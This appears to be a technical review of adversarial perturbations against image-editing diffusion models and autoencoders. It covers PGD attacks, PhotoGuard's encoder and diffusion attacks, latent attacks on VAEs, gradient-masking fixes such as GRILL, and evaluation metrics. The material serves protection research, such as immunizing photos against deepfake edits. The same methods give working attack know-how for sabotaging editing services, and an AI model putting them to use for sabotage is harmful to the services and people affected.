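# Adversarial examples in image-conditioned generative models: how small changes to an input image alter the output

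## What it means to attack a model that generates images

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a machine-learning model go wrong. Researchers first studied such inputs in classifiers, which label pictures. Models that generate pictures have the same weakness when they take a picture as input, as photo editors do. Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, demonstrated it with a photo of two men watching a tennis match. They gave the photo to Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image model, with a mask that protected only the men's heads from editing and the prompt "A photo of two men in a wedding". The model returned a plausible wedding picture. They then changed the photo's colour values by at most 16 levels out of 255, which they judged too little for the eye to notice, and repeated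 the edit. The result was plainly unrealistic.

The photo in this example is the conditioning image, the picture given to a generative model to steer its output, and the small change is the perturbation. Salman and colleagues call the procedure immunization because the owner of a photo applies it before posting so that later edits fail. It is technically an attack on the editing model, since someone who wanted to sabotage an editing service would run the same computation.

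Before perturbing a photo, Salman and colleagues searched for a random seed that gave a good edit of the clean version, and they reused that seed for the perturbed version. Otherwise, they could not have told whether a bad edit came from the perturbation or from an unlucky seed.

### From a wrong label to a wrong picture

For a classifier the definition is short. Write $f$ for the classifier, $x$ for an image, and $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss, a number that grows as the prediction moves away from a given label. Le, Phung and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-DreamBooth*, give the two standard forms. An untargeted attack looks for the perturbation $\delta$, no larger than a limit $\epsilon$, that makes the loss on the correct label as large as possible. A targeted attack picks a wrong label and makes the loss on that one as small as possible:

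$$\delta_{\text{untargeted}}=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta),\,y_{\text{true}}),\qquad \delta_{\text{targeted}}=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta),\,y_{\text{target}})$$

Checking the result is trivial, since the label either changed or stayed the same.

An image editor has no single correct output $y_{\text{true}}$, because many different wedding pictures would satisfy the same request. The model samples one of them at random, and the text influences the result as much as the photo does. In *SPIN*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore write the editor as $G(x,c;\omega)$, where $c$ is the instruction and $\omega$ stands for the random numbers used in sampling. They use the edit of the clean photo as the reference and look for the perturbation that moves the output furthest from it, keeping $c$ and $\omega$ the same for both edits.

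That covers one instruction and one draw. A person who perturbs a photo before posting it knows neither the instruction nor the random numbers that a later user will bring, so the quantity of interest is an average over both:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{c,\omega}\big[D\big(G(x+\delta,c;\omega),\,G(x,c;\omega)\big)\big]$$

Here $D$ is some distance between images. The targeted version swaps the clean edit for a picture of the attacker's choice, such as a plain grey square, and minimises the distance to it:

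$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{c,\omega}\big[D\big(G(x+\delta,c;\omega),\,y_{\text{target}}\big)\big]$$

In *DiffusionGuard*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2024) define the targeted goal as an average over the noise for a given prompt and mask. Leaving the prompt out of the average makes the perturbation less effective under new prompts. In *Semantic Mismatch and Perceptual Degradation*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the EditShield method on Stable Diffusion 3 and counted 50% of edits as failed under the prompt used to compute the perturbation, against 26% under new prompts. Newer methods lose less of their effect. When Gu and colleagues tested their perturbations on five unseen instructions per image, with unseen seeds, the failure rate fell from 90% to 85% on one editor and from 94% to 91% on another.

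Commercial services put a moderation classifier next to the generator, so both definitions apply to them. *MIRAGE* (2026) protects photos by causing a false moderation decision.

### How a diffusion model makes an image

Most of the generators under attack are diffusion models. Developers train such a model by spoiling images with noise and teaching a network to find the noise. Given a clean image $x_0$ and Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$, the noisy version at step $t$ is

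$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows, so that the last versions are almost pure noise. A network called the denoiser receives $x_t$, the step number and the prompt, and predicts $\varepsilon$. Training minimises the squared error of that prediction. To generate a picture, the sampler starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at every step until an image is left.

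Running diffusion directly on pixels (pixel diffusion) takes a lot of computation at high resolution. Latent diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, instead use an encoder $\mathcal{E}$ to compress the image into a smaller array, the latent $z=\mathcal{E}(x)$. They add and remove noise in the latent, and a decoder turns the final latent back into pixels. Some newer models use flow matching, which mixes latent and noise along a straight line, $z_t=(1-t)z_0+t\varepsilon$, and trains the network to predict the direction $\varepsilon-z_0$. These models still generate images through repeated small corrections.

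An adversarial example can also be defined without reference to the output. In *Adversarial Example Does Good*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023) define it as the image within the size limit to which the diffusion model assigns the lowest probability, $\arg\min_\delta p_\theta(x+\delta)$. Because that probability can't be computed exactly, they instead maximise the denoiser's training loss, drawing fresh noise for each gradient step so that the steps together approximate the average over noise.

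This argument has a gap because the training objective is an upper bound on $-\log p_\theta$, and raising an upper bound does not guarantee that the quantity under it rises. The case for the method therefore rests on its experiments. However, Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023) found in *Toward Effective Protection Against Diffusion Based Mimicry Through Score Distillation* that *minimising* the same loss also spoils edits, by blurring them. The training loss is therefore a useful target for an attack, but a high loss cannot be what makes the attack succeed.

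### Where the conditioning image enters

A perturbation's effect depends on how the conditioning image enters the model. *SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021) adds noise to the image up to an intermediate time $t_0$ and runs the denoiser from there. At $t_0=0$ the output is the unchanged input, and at $t_0=1$ it is an unrelated random picture. Between these extremes, more noise makes the result more realistic but less faithful to the input, and Meng and colleagues found that values from 0.3 to 0.6 work well for reasonable inputs. The noise is meant to mask unnatural details such as the edges of brush strokes. It can presumably mask part of a perturbation too, but in a latent model the encoder processes the image before the noise is added, and may already have amplified a change that was tiny in pixels.

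Other editing models take the image as extra input channels. *InstructPix2Pix* (Brooks, Holynski and Efros, 2022) encodes the photo and stacks its latent on top of the noisy latent at the first layer of the denoiser. The photo's latent has no added noise and is present at every step. Separate guidance scales set how strongly the result follows the photo and the text. Inpainting models, which redraw a chosen region of a picture, take a mask and the masked photo in the same way. Choi and colleagues point out that only the part of the perturbation inside the region the mask keeps reaches the model, so a user who draws a different mask discards some of it. They also note that the order of generation changes. An ordinary diffusion model settles coarse outlines first and details late, while an inpainting model already produces a detailed face at the first denoising step, probably because its training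 rewards copying the kept region.

*IP-Adapter* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) conditions the denoiser on features extracted from an image, not on the image's pixels or latents. A frozen encoder from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, reduces the picture to one vector, and a small projection network turns that vector into four feature vectors. The denoiser processes these and the text in separate attention layers, then adds the two outputs together. A perturbation therefore has no effect by this route unless it changes the vector that the CLIP encoder produces.

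*FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) makes the photo part of a sequence. A frozen autoencoder turns the photo into tokens (short vectors, each representing a patch of the image), and the model appends these context tokens to the tokens of the picture it is generating. Position codes of the form $(0,h,w)$ for the new picture and $(1,h,w)$ for the photo distinguish the two. Every token can attend to every other, so an altered patch of the photo can in principle affect any part of the output. Batifol and colleagues also tried stacking channels, as InstructPix2Pix does, and found it performed worse.

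Image-to-video models take a still image, typically as the first frame of a clip, and generate the remaining frames from it. A perturbation to that one image can therefore affect many generated frames.

### Computing the perturbation

Nearly everyone computes a perturbation for a single image with projected gradient descent (PGD). It repeats one update:

$$\delta_{k+1}=\Pi_{\epsilon}\big[\delta_k+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\mathcal{L}(x+\delta_k)\big)\big]$$

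The gradient $\nabla_\delta\mathcal{L}$ gives the direction in which to slightly change each colour value of each pixel to raise the attacker's objective. Using only its sign moves every value by the same step $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ then cuts any change that exceeds the limit back to it, and a further clip keeps pixel values in their valid range. A targeted attack subtracts the step instead of adding it. Gu and colleagues start from $\delta=0$ and take 20 steps of 1/255 under a limit of 8/255, so a value can reach the limit after eight steps and still change direction in the remaining twelve.

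Attacks rarely use the distance between finished edits as the loss in this formula, because computing its gradient means backpropagating through every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory and time. Xue and colleagues identify two common substitutes. One is the denoiser's training loss, which Liang and colleagues use. The other leaves out the denoiser and moves the latent of the photo toward the latent of some other picture $y$, by minimising $\|\mathcal{E}(x+\delta)-\mathcal{E}(y)\|_2^2$.

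Either way, the attacker needs the weights of a model. If the target model's weights are secret, the attacker computes the perturbation on a different model, called the surrogate, and hopes that it also works on the target. It is usually less effective there. In tests by Dong and colleagues, perturbations computed on Stable Diffusion 3 made 79% of that model's edits fail, while perturbations computed with the same method on InstructPix2Pix made 49% of Stable Diffusion 3's edits fail.

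The limit $\epsilon$, called the budget, is the largest change allowed to any single colour value. An ordinary image file stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. On a scale from 0 to 1, one level is 1/255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value move by up to eight levels in either direction. Many models instead take pixels on a scale from −1 to 1, which is twice as wide, so the same eight levels become 16/255. Budgets from different papers therefore cannot be compared without checking the scale. Gu and colleagues use a budget of 8/255 on the scale from 0 to 1, and *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) uses 16/255 on the scale from −1 to 1, so both allow the same change.

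A budget limits how much each value can change, but not how many values can change. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values, and PGD can shift them all in a coordinated pattern, which is why such small changes are enough. In *Architecture-Agnostic Feature Synergy for Universal Defense Against Heterogeneous Generative Threats* (2026), a budget of 2/255 noticeably disturbs SDEdit results, and at 16/255 the outputs lose the person's identity altogether. For video, *I2V-DETACH* (2026) uses 8/255 by default and reports competitive protection at 4/255.

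It is not settled whether such changes are invisible, though many abstracts call them "imperceptible." Salman and colleagues chose 16/255 as small enough to escape notice. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) found perturbations hard to see at 4/255 and more pronounced above 8/255, where they are visible when zoomed in.

### Deciding whether an edit failed

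The usual test edits the clean photo and the perturbed one with the same prompt and seed, then compares the two outputs. PSNR expresses their average squared pixel difference in decibels, and SSIM compares their local brightness, contrast and structure, with 1 for identical pictures. Both scores fall as the pictures diverge. LPIPS measures how much a pretrained vision network's internal responses to the two pictures differ, so it rises as they diverge. FID compares two sets of pictures by the statistics of their network features, so it can't be used to assess a single edit.

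For portraits, researchers also measure identity similarity. A face-recognition network turns each face into a vector, and the cosine between two vectors measures how alike the faces are. Batifol and colleagues use such a score to show that their editor preserves faces, which is what an attacker wants to prevent.

Researchers also use PSNR and LPIPS to compare the photo before and after perturbation. Here they want the opposite result, a high PSNR and a low LPIPS, because the perturbation should be hard to see. When Le and colleagues raised their perturbation budget from 0.01 to 0.15, the PSNR of the perturbed photos fell from 48.74 to 25.97 and their LPIPS rose from 0.01 to 0.50.

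Scores on edits need a baseline. Salman and colleagues added plain random noise, as strong as their computed perturbations, and described the resulting edits as almost identical to the clean ones. Yet those edits had an SSIM of only 0.75 and an FID of 82.57. Their strongest attack reached 0.50 and 167.6. An SSIM of 0.75 on its own would look like a partial success, and here it means that nothing much happened. (FID is also unreliable on sets as small as their 60 edits.)

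Dong and colleagues raise the more basic objection that an output can differ from the clean edit without having failed. In their example, the prompt "make her a witch" gave the woman in the clean photo heavy witch make-up. When the photo was immunized with either of two earlier methods, the editor gave her things like a pointed hat. The PSNR against the clean edit differed widely between the two methods (14.50 and 21.32), but both pictures still showed a witch, as the prompt asked.

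They propose to count an immunization as successful if the edit fails, meaning that the output does not carry out the prompt or is too degraded to use. Two multimodal language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, evaluate each edit. The Immunization Success Rate is the share of edits that both models classify as failed.

Their tables support the objection, though the comparison they highlight is weak. On InstructPix2Pix, a method called MIST beats another called ACE on LPIPS (0.4420 against 0.4258) but has a lower success rate (64% against 68%). With 100 images, that four-point difference could be chance. Their results for the editor HQ-Edit, which cover 500 combinations of image and unseen prompt, are better evidence. Two methods with practically the same LPIPS (0.6451 and 0.6459) have success rates of 51% and 69%, a difference that LPIPS alone would not show.

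The new measure also has problems. Dong and colleagues checked it on 150 samples with three human evaluators. The language models agreed with the humans on 74% of final verdicts, and the humans agreed with one another on 76%. These figures are close, but neither is high for a yes-or-no question. The tables also give no rate for unprotected photos. Editing models sometimes fail on those too, so part of every success rate may not be caused by the perturbation. Rates are also not comparable across papers, since Gu and colleagues use the measure with different judge models and images.

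Neither criterion measures whether the person is still recognisable. If an edit produced a flawless witch with a stranger's face, the immunization would count as a failure, although the woman in the photo might be content with that result. Le and colleagues include a mismatched identity among their conditions for success, and that condition seems hard to leave out for photos of people.

### Perturbing an input and poisoning a training set

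Much of the work on protecting pictures deals with a different threat. Somebody collects a handful of photos of a person, or paintings by an artist, and fine-tunes an existing model on them, often with DreamBooth, until it can produce new pictures of that person or in that style. Perturbing the collected pictures poisons the training data, and the perturbation acts through the model's trained weights. *Glaze* (2023) uses this approach, so a model trained on the treated artworks learns the wrong style for the artist.

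The mathematics has an extra level. In the formulation of Le and colleagues, the defender chooses perturbations $\delta_i$ for photos $x_i$ so that the *retrained* model does badly on the clean photos:

$$\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_N}\ \sum_i\mathcal{L}(\theta^*,x_i)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_i\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta,\,x_i+\delta_i)$$

Every trial perturbation changes the model it has to work against. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (2026) keeps the same structure and counts protection as successful when the retrained model reproduces the subject poorly. An attack at generation time has no inner problem, because the weights $\theta$ stay fixed and only the input changes. From here on, "attack" means an attack at generation time. Some methods serve both purposes. For example, Liang and colleagues tested theirs on textual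 inversion, which learns a new word for a subject from several pictures, and on direct image-to-image generation.

Protection also fails differently in the two settings. Poisoning weakens when clean pictures get into the collection. Le and colleagues trained models on four photos each and measured identity similarity between the generated faces and the real person. It was 0.33 with all four photos perturbed, 0.53 with two, 0.61 with one, and 0.63 with none. Clean photos elsewhere on the internet don't improve an edit of a perturbed one, because the editor works only from the picture it receives.

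## Autoencoders: small input changes that alter a reconstruction

The first generative models that researchers attacked through their input were autoencoders, which compress an image into a latent and then reconstruct the image from it. Stable Diffusion contains one, so failures found in small autoencoders may also occur there. These failures are easy to recognise because the output should match the input.

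*Adversarial Examples for Generative Models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017) describes two people who save bandwidth by sending each other latents instead of pictures. They and an attacker all have copies of the same autoencoder. The attacker puts a picture of a kitten on a web page. The sender likes it and transmits its latent, which the receiver's decoder turns into a request to send money to the attacker's bank account. Storage has the same weakness, since people may compress a picture and open it much later.

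Kos and colleagues attacked variational autoencoders (VAEs) and a related model, the VAE-GAN. A VAE's encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each latent value, and the decoder reconstructs the image from a random sample of that distribution. The training loss penalizes reconstruction error and distributions that differ from a standard bell curve. A VAE-GAN adds a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish reconstructions from real pictures, and produces noticeably better reconstructions. Kos and colleagues mostly decoded the mean instead of a random sample, but most attacks still worked when they did sample.

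### Three attacks on the same model

Kos and colleagues set no hard budget. They penalised the size of the perturbation and let an optimiser weigh it against the goal of the attack:

$$\min_{x^*}\ \lambda\,\|x-x^*\|_2+\mathcal{L}(x^*)$$

Here $x$ is the original picture, $x^*$ the perturbed one, and $\lambda$ the price of a large change. They tried three versions of $\mathcal{L}$.

The first attack trains a classifier to recognise digits from the frozen autoencoder's latents, then applies a standard adversarial attack to that classifier. The second attack uses the VAE's own loss, but the reconstruction term compares the reconstruction of $x^*$ with the reconstruction of a target image $x_t$, so every optimisation step needs a full pass through the decoder. The third attack does not use the decoder. It moves the latent of $x^*$ toward the latent of $x_t$, as some later attacks on Stable Diffusion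 did.

They ran these attacks on MNIST (small grey images of handwritten digits), SVHN (photos of house numbers) and CelebA (celebrity faces, scaled down to 64 by 64 pixels). Faces have no natural classes, so they left the classifier attack out there. For the two digit sets they report the following averages:

| Attack | Root-mean-square pixel change (MNIST / SVHN) | Seconds per 1,000 images (MNIST / SVHN) |
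|---|---|---|
| Through a classifier | 0.120 / 0.032 | 277 / 274 |
| Through the VAE loss | 0.131 / 0.043 | 734 / 895 |
| Through the latent | 0.105 / 0.051 | 236 / 242 |

On MNIST, the classifier attack led the classifier to assign the target label to nearly every perturbed image, but many reconstructions were still wrong. When the target was a 4, none of the reconstructions passed as a 4, and most looked like a 5. Kos and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's mistakes. It sometimes gives a confident label to a latent far from anything in the training data, and the decoder cannot make a plausible digit from such a latent. They therefore counted successes by encoding each reconstruction again and classifying the result.

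The latent attack did much better. Almost every digit steered toward a 0 was reconstructed as a 0. With one random picture of an 8 as the target, however, the attack never produced an 8. Using the average latent of all the 8s in the training set instead raised the success rate to between 12% and 100%, depending on the original digit.

Kos and colleagues also report identical MNIST results for the VAE-loss attack and the latent attack when both used the same target images. The two tables agree to a hundredth of a percent for all 90 pairs of digits, which is unlikely for two different losses, so one table is probably a copy of the other. Another table for the VAE-loss attack has different numbers that are broadly as high, so the two attacks seem about equally good.

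On house numbers, about 85 of 100 reconstructions were convincing zeros after the latent attack, compared with about 5 after the VAE-loss attack. The classifier attack did not work at any setting tried. However, the perturbations were not always subtle. Of the twelve perturbed house numbers shown for the latent attack, two already looked like zeros before reconstruction, and two more could pass for either the original digit or a zero.

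On faces, the latent attack reproduced the target well in most cases, but the VAE-loss attack did better with slightly smaller perturbations (a root-mean-square change of 0.081 against 0.088). This contradicts Kos and colleagues' conclusion that the latent attack consistently gives the best results, although their evidence does support it for house numbers and for speed. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, a change of 0.088 is about 22 levels out of 255, well above what a budget of 8/255 allows.

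Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, tried a latent attack at about the same time and found it less effective. Perturbations of the size that fools a classifier left their reconstructions almost unchanged. To bring a reconstruction closer to the target, they had to distort the input nearly proportionally more. They had hoped that the distance to the target would drop suddenly at some point. Attacking the output directly only blurred the reconstruction.

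They then found that a classifier's raw scores also shift in proportion to the perturbation. Its last layer converts those scores into probabilities, which turns a steady shift into a sudden change of label. An autoencoder has no such step, which may be much of the reason it seemed harder to attack.

### How tiny changes add up

Calculus predicts a proportional response for small enough changes. Write $E$ for the encoder and $D$ for the decoder. The Jacobian of a component is the table of its partial derivatives, which give the change in each output value per unit of change in each input value. To first order, a perturbation $\delta$ changes the reconstruction by

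$$D(E(x+\delta))-D(E(x))\approx J_D\,J_E\,\delta$$

The gain of a component is the size of the change that leaves it divided by the size of the change that enters it. If one measures both sizes by Euclidean length, the largest gain a matrix can produce is its largest singular value, $\sigma_{\max}$. For the two components together,

$$\frac{\|J_D J_E\,\delta\|_2}{\|\delta\|_2}\ \le\ \sigma_{\max}(J_D)\,\sigma_{\max}(J_E)$$

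and a longer chain of layers simply adds factors. The bound is often loose. The whole chain reaches it only if the change that the encoder amplifies most comes out in exactly the direction that the decoder amplifies most.

An attacker with a budget faces a slightly different problem, since the budget limits each pixel value separately and not the overall length. Let $v$ be the direction in which the attacker wants to push the latent. The push along $v$ is a sum with one term per pixel value, $v^\top J_E\,\delta=\sum_i (J_E^\top v)_i\,\delta_i$. It is largest if every $\delta_i$ goes to its limit with the same sign as its coefficient:

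$$\delta^*=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(J_E^\top v)$$

*Off the Rails* (2026) gives this formula for the image encoder of a self-driving planner. It also explains why PGD uses only the sign of the gradient.

Consider a toy encoder with a single latent value, $z=\sum_i w_i x_i$, which sums the 192 colour values of an 8 by 8 patch. Every weight is either $+0.05$ or $-0.05$, and the budget is 8/255, or about 0.0314. If the signs of the perturbation match the signs of the weights, all 192 contributions point the same way. If the signs are random, most contributions cancel, and the typical size of the sum grows only with the square root of their number:

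$$\text{matched: } 192\times0.05\times0.0314\approx0.30\qquad\text{random: } \sqrt{192}\times0.05\times0.0314\approx0.022$$

The matched perturbation is about 14 times as effective, though it moves no pixel value further than before. Training pushes a VAE's latent values toward a spread of about 1, so a shift of 0.30 is considerable. In a control experiment on MNIST, Kos and colleagues found that random noise as strong as their computed perturbations barely changed the reconstructions.

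The toy encoder also shows why a gain means little without a stated norm. Relative to the largest change in any pixel value, the gain is $0.30/0.0314\approx9.6$. Relative to the perturbation's Euclidean length, which is $\sqrt{192}\times0.0314\approx0.43$, the gain is only 0.69, so by that measure the encoder shrinks the perturbation.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) showed that the shift grows as $\epsilon mn$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ the number of inputs. The paper studied classifiers, but the same arithmetic applies here. A 16 by 16 patch has four times as many values as an 8 by 8 one. With unchanged weights, the matched shift would rise to 1.20 and the random one to 0.043. But networks with more inputs usually have smaller weights. If the weights halve, the matched shift is 0.60 and the random one stays at 0.022, so the advantage of a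 coordinated perturbation still doubles.

Real encoders stack many nonlinear layers, and each latent value depends on a much larger patch. Their Jacobian describes them only in the immediate neighbourhood of the clean image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested how far the linear approximation holds by tracing classifiers along straight lines from an image. The networks were significantly less linear along the direction of a gradient-sign attack than along random directions, which is one reason to recompute the gradient after every small step, as PGD does. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) uses singular vectors to probe the local sensitivity of networks that predict brain responses, and explicitly warns that these vectors do not literally predict the strength of an attack.

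*Off the Rails* infers that a perturbation budget of 8/255 can shift an encoder's features by orders of magnitude more than the pixels. It bases this on an upper bound on how much the encoder can amplify a change, but actual perturbations may fall far short of that bound. Finding the real shift requires measuring it in an actual encoder, such as Stable Diffusion's.

### Attacks that lose their gradient

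The same chain of Jacobians can also make an attack fail. To compute a gradient, the attacker starts with the gradient $g$ of the loss at the output and multiplies it by the transposed Jacobian of each layer, from last to first:

$$\nabla_\delta\mathcal{L}=J_1^\top J_2^\top\cdots J_n^\top\,g$$

*Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues, 2025) argues that layers in autoencoders often shrink parts of the gradient to almost nothing. If a layer has one singular value of 10 and another of 0.001, the part of the gradient that lies along the second direction shrinks by a factor of a thousand, and a few such layers in a row nearly eliminate it. The paper measures this imbalance by the condition number, the ratio of a layer's largest to its smallest singular value. Some imbalance is unavoidable, because an encoder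 that compresses many numbers into few must ignore some directions, and training can add more.

An autoencoder with a nearly singular layer can have a weak gradient at the clean image and still be vulnerable to small perturbations. The layer shrinks a perturbation on the forward pass as much as it shrinks the gradient on the backward pass, so in a purely linear network a weak gradient would mean that there was little damage to find. A nonlinear network, however, can be flat around the clean image and steep a little further away, still within the perturbation budget. An optimiser that has lost its gradient never reaches the steep region, and the experimenter then wrongly records the model as robust.

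Their attack, GRILL (ALMA in the paper's first version), collects gradient from every layer. Let $d_k$ be the distance between the clean and the perturbed activations after layer $k$, and $d_{\text{out}}$ the distance between the two reconstructions. GRILL maximises the product $d_{\text{out}}\sum_k d_k$, whose gradient has two parts:

$$\Big(\sum_k d_k\Big)\nabla d_{\text{out}}\;+\;d_{\text{out}}\sum_k\nabla d_k$$

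When nearly singular layers wipe out $\nabla d_{\text{out}}$, the second part of the gradient survives, because gradients from the early layers reach the input without passing through the nearly singular ones. The factor $d_{\text{out}}$ is a single number, so it affects only the second part's weight relative to the first, not its direction. Both factors are zero at the clean image, so the attack has to start from a little random noise. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues also tried using condition numbers to give badly conditioned layers less weight, which helped noticeably on the worst-conditioned autoencoder.

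They computed one perturbation per model for a whole test set and measured how far the reconstructions moved. GRILL's gains over earlier attacks were generally larger on models with worse conditioning. It moved the reconstructions of NVAE, which has near-zero singular values throughout, 38% to 57% further than the earlier attacks did. On DiffAE, where the final encoder layer is badly conditioned, it moved them 14% to 16% further than the strongest earlier attack. On two mildly affected models, GRILL did about as well as existing attacks. On a third, TC-VAE, it gained up to 13% although no layer was badly conditioned, so lost gradients don't fully explain the gains. GRILL's advantage grew when they added a defence that pulls latents back toward likely values, with up to 102% more damage to NVAE than the strongest earlier attack.

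For NVAE and DiffAE, GRILL was compared only with attacks on the latent, not with attacks on the output, because decoding in these models takes a lot of computation. The DiffAE perturbations are also hard to call small, since their budget was 0.21 to 0.30, more than three times 8/255 even on the wider pixel scale.

Still, the result casts doubt on earlier reports that autoencoders resist attack. Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, found that no attack could convincingly produce the target image while keeping the change to the input imperceptible. They scored resistance from 0 to 100, and DRAW, which builds its output over several steps and uses attention to select part of the image at each step, was by far the most resistant model. With 16 steps, DRAW scored 95 against attacks on the latent but only 47 against attacks on the output.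 Without attention, it scored 75 and 26, and a plain VAE scored 25 and 27. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues averaged over both kinds of attack, but a real attacker would use whichever works better. By that standard, DRAW without attention is hardly more resistant than the plain VAE. The full DRAW model keeps an advantage, although nobody has shown that it would hold against GRILL.

Gradient masking appeared earlier in research on classifiers. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) recounts how several defences accepted at a major 2018 conference relied on it, meaning that they hid useful gradients from the attacker without removing the weakness. Other researchers broke these defences soon after they were accepted. In autoencoders, ordinary training can produce gradient masking even without a defence.

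### Changing the latent directly

An attacker who can change the latent directly doesn't need the encoder. Lu and Chen (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space*, consider an attacker who interferes with the channel between sender and receiver. They ran PGD on the latent, limiting its Euclidean distance from the original, either to damage the reconstruction as much as possible or to turn it all black. This isolates how much the decoder amplifies a small change.

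On MNIST, where the latent had ten values, moving the latent by a distance of 1.0 was enough to turn reconstructions almost entirely black. A random latent from a ten-dimensional standard normal distribution has a length of about 3.2, so this shift was roughly a third of the usual length. The damage was already clear at a distance of 0.5. Reconstructions of clothing and faces also got worse as the distance grew.

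Lu and Chen conclude that deterministic autoencoders, whose encoder outputs a latent without variance, are more robust than variational ones. They use the area under the SSIM curve to measure how well quality holds up as the attack grows stronger. On MNIST, a deterministic model scored 0.203 and its variational counterpart scored 0.183. On faces, the two scores were nearly equal, at 0.2252 and 0.2243.

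Lu and Chen also tested VAEs with a setting $\beta$ that pushes the latent values to represent separate features, such as the slant and thickness of a digit. As they raised $\beta$ from 1 to 50, the decoder's robustness score fell from 0.084 to 0.074. Earlier studies they cite found that a larger $\beta$ makes such models *more* robust to perturbed pictures. Both results can be true, because an encoder that packs its latents into half the range halves every incoming perturbation, but the decoder must then react twice as strongly to tell the latents apart. The product $J_DJ_E$ stays the same while each factor changes. Lu and Chen don't test this explanation, but it implies that a fixed distance in one model's latent may be a larger disturbance than the same distance in another's.

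### From reconstruction to altered faces

Ruiz, Bargal and Sclaroff (2020), in *Disrupting Deepfakes*, extended these attacks to models that change a picture instead of copying it. They studied image-translation GANs, which are generators trained against a discriminator, including StarGAN, which changes attributes such as hair colour or age, and GANimation, which changes facial expressions. They wanted to immunize images so that any later edit would produce a visibly broken face. Any obvious damage was enough, so they needed no target image and maximised the distance between $G(x+\delta)$ and $G(x)$.

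With a perturbation budget of 0.05 and 20 gradient steps, the attack disrupted StarGAN's output on all 50 test photos for every attribute. The average change per output value was 1.13, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1. The pixels presumably ran from −1 to 1, which would make the budget about six levels out of 255. The same budget disrupted only 35% of GANimation's outputs, and twice the budget disrupted 94%. GANimation computes a mask that marks which parts of the face to repaint and keeps the rest of the photo, which probably limits how far a perturbation can spread.

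Ruiz and colleagues also adapted the latent attack of Kos and colleagues and applied it to each internal layer of StarGAN in turn. The best layer gave a squared output error of 0.82, compared with 1.37 for their own attack on the output. This reverses the result on house numbers, but there Kos and colleagues were trying to produce a particular picture. Ruiz and colleagues were trying to cause the largest possible error, and they scored both attacks by that error, which their own attack maximises directly.

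On GANimation, a perturbation computed for the wrong expression disrupted 46% of outputs, while one computed for the right expression disrupted 69%. When Ruiz and colleagues switched to a different expression at every gradient step, the resulting perturbation disrupted 76%. They don't explain why it did better than the one for the right expression.

Blurring the photo before use is a simple form of purification, which means processing a picture to remove a perturbation. When the attacker knew the blur and included it in the gradient computation, the attack still disrupted 89% of StarGAN outputs. When the attacker did not know the blur, a light one could stop the perturbation from working without reducing the quality of the edit. Ruiz and colleagues restored much of the effect by cycling through different types and strengths of blur during the computation, as they had done with expressions.

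## Photo editing with Stable Diffusion: the shift in the encoder

Stable Diffusion passes every photo through a variational autoencoder before editing it, so an attack that disrupts the encoder should also disrupt the edit. Salman and colleagues tested this with PhotoGuard, the program behind the tennis and wedding pictures. PhotoGuard has an encoder attack, which uses only the encoder, and a diffusion attack, which uses the whole editor. They ran both on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 200 gradient steps of 2/255 under a budget of 16/255.

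### PhotoGuard's two attacks

The encoder attack begins with a picture of the attacker's choice, such as a plain grey square. The attacker encodes it once to get a target latent $z_{\text{targ}}$, then uses PGD to move the photo's latent toward it:

$$\delta_{\text{encoder}}=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \|\mathcal{E}(x+\delta)-z_{\text{targ}}\|_2^2$$

A person still sees the original photo, but its latent now resembles that of a grey square. In one test, Salman and colleagues gave the model a photo of a white cow with the prompt "black cow on the beach". It drew a realistic black cow from the clean photo and failed to do so from the perturbed one. (The pseudocode in their appendix subtracts the accumulated perturbation again at every step, which would soon exceed the budget. This is presumably a slip.)

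The encoder attack leaves the prompt in force. In the tennis example, the two men still wore wedding suits, though the picture had visible flaws. Salman and colleagues designed the diffusion attack to suppress the prompt as well. It compares the finished edit with a target picture:

$$\delta_{\text{diffusion}}=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \|f(x+\delta)-x_{\text{targ}}\|_2^2$$

Here $f$ is the whole editor, including the encoder, the prompt, every denoising step and the decoder. After this attack the wedding suits disappeared.

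Backpropagating through every denoising step needed more memory than a 40 GB graphics card has, so Salman and colleagues backpropagated through only a few steps. Xue and colleagues point out that the attack also requires the attacker to know in advance how the photo will be edited, which limits its practical use.

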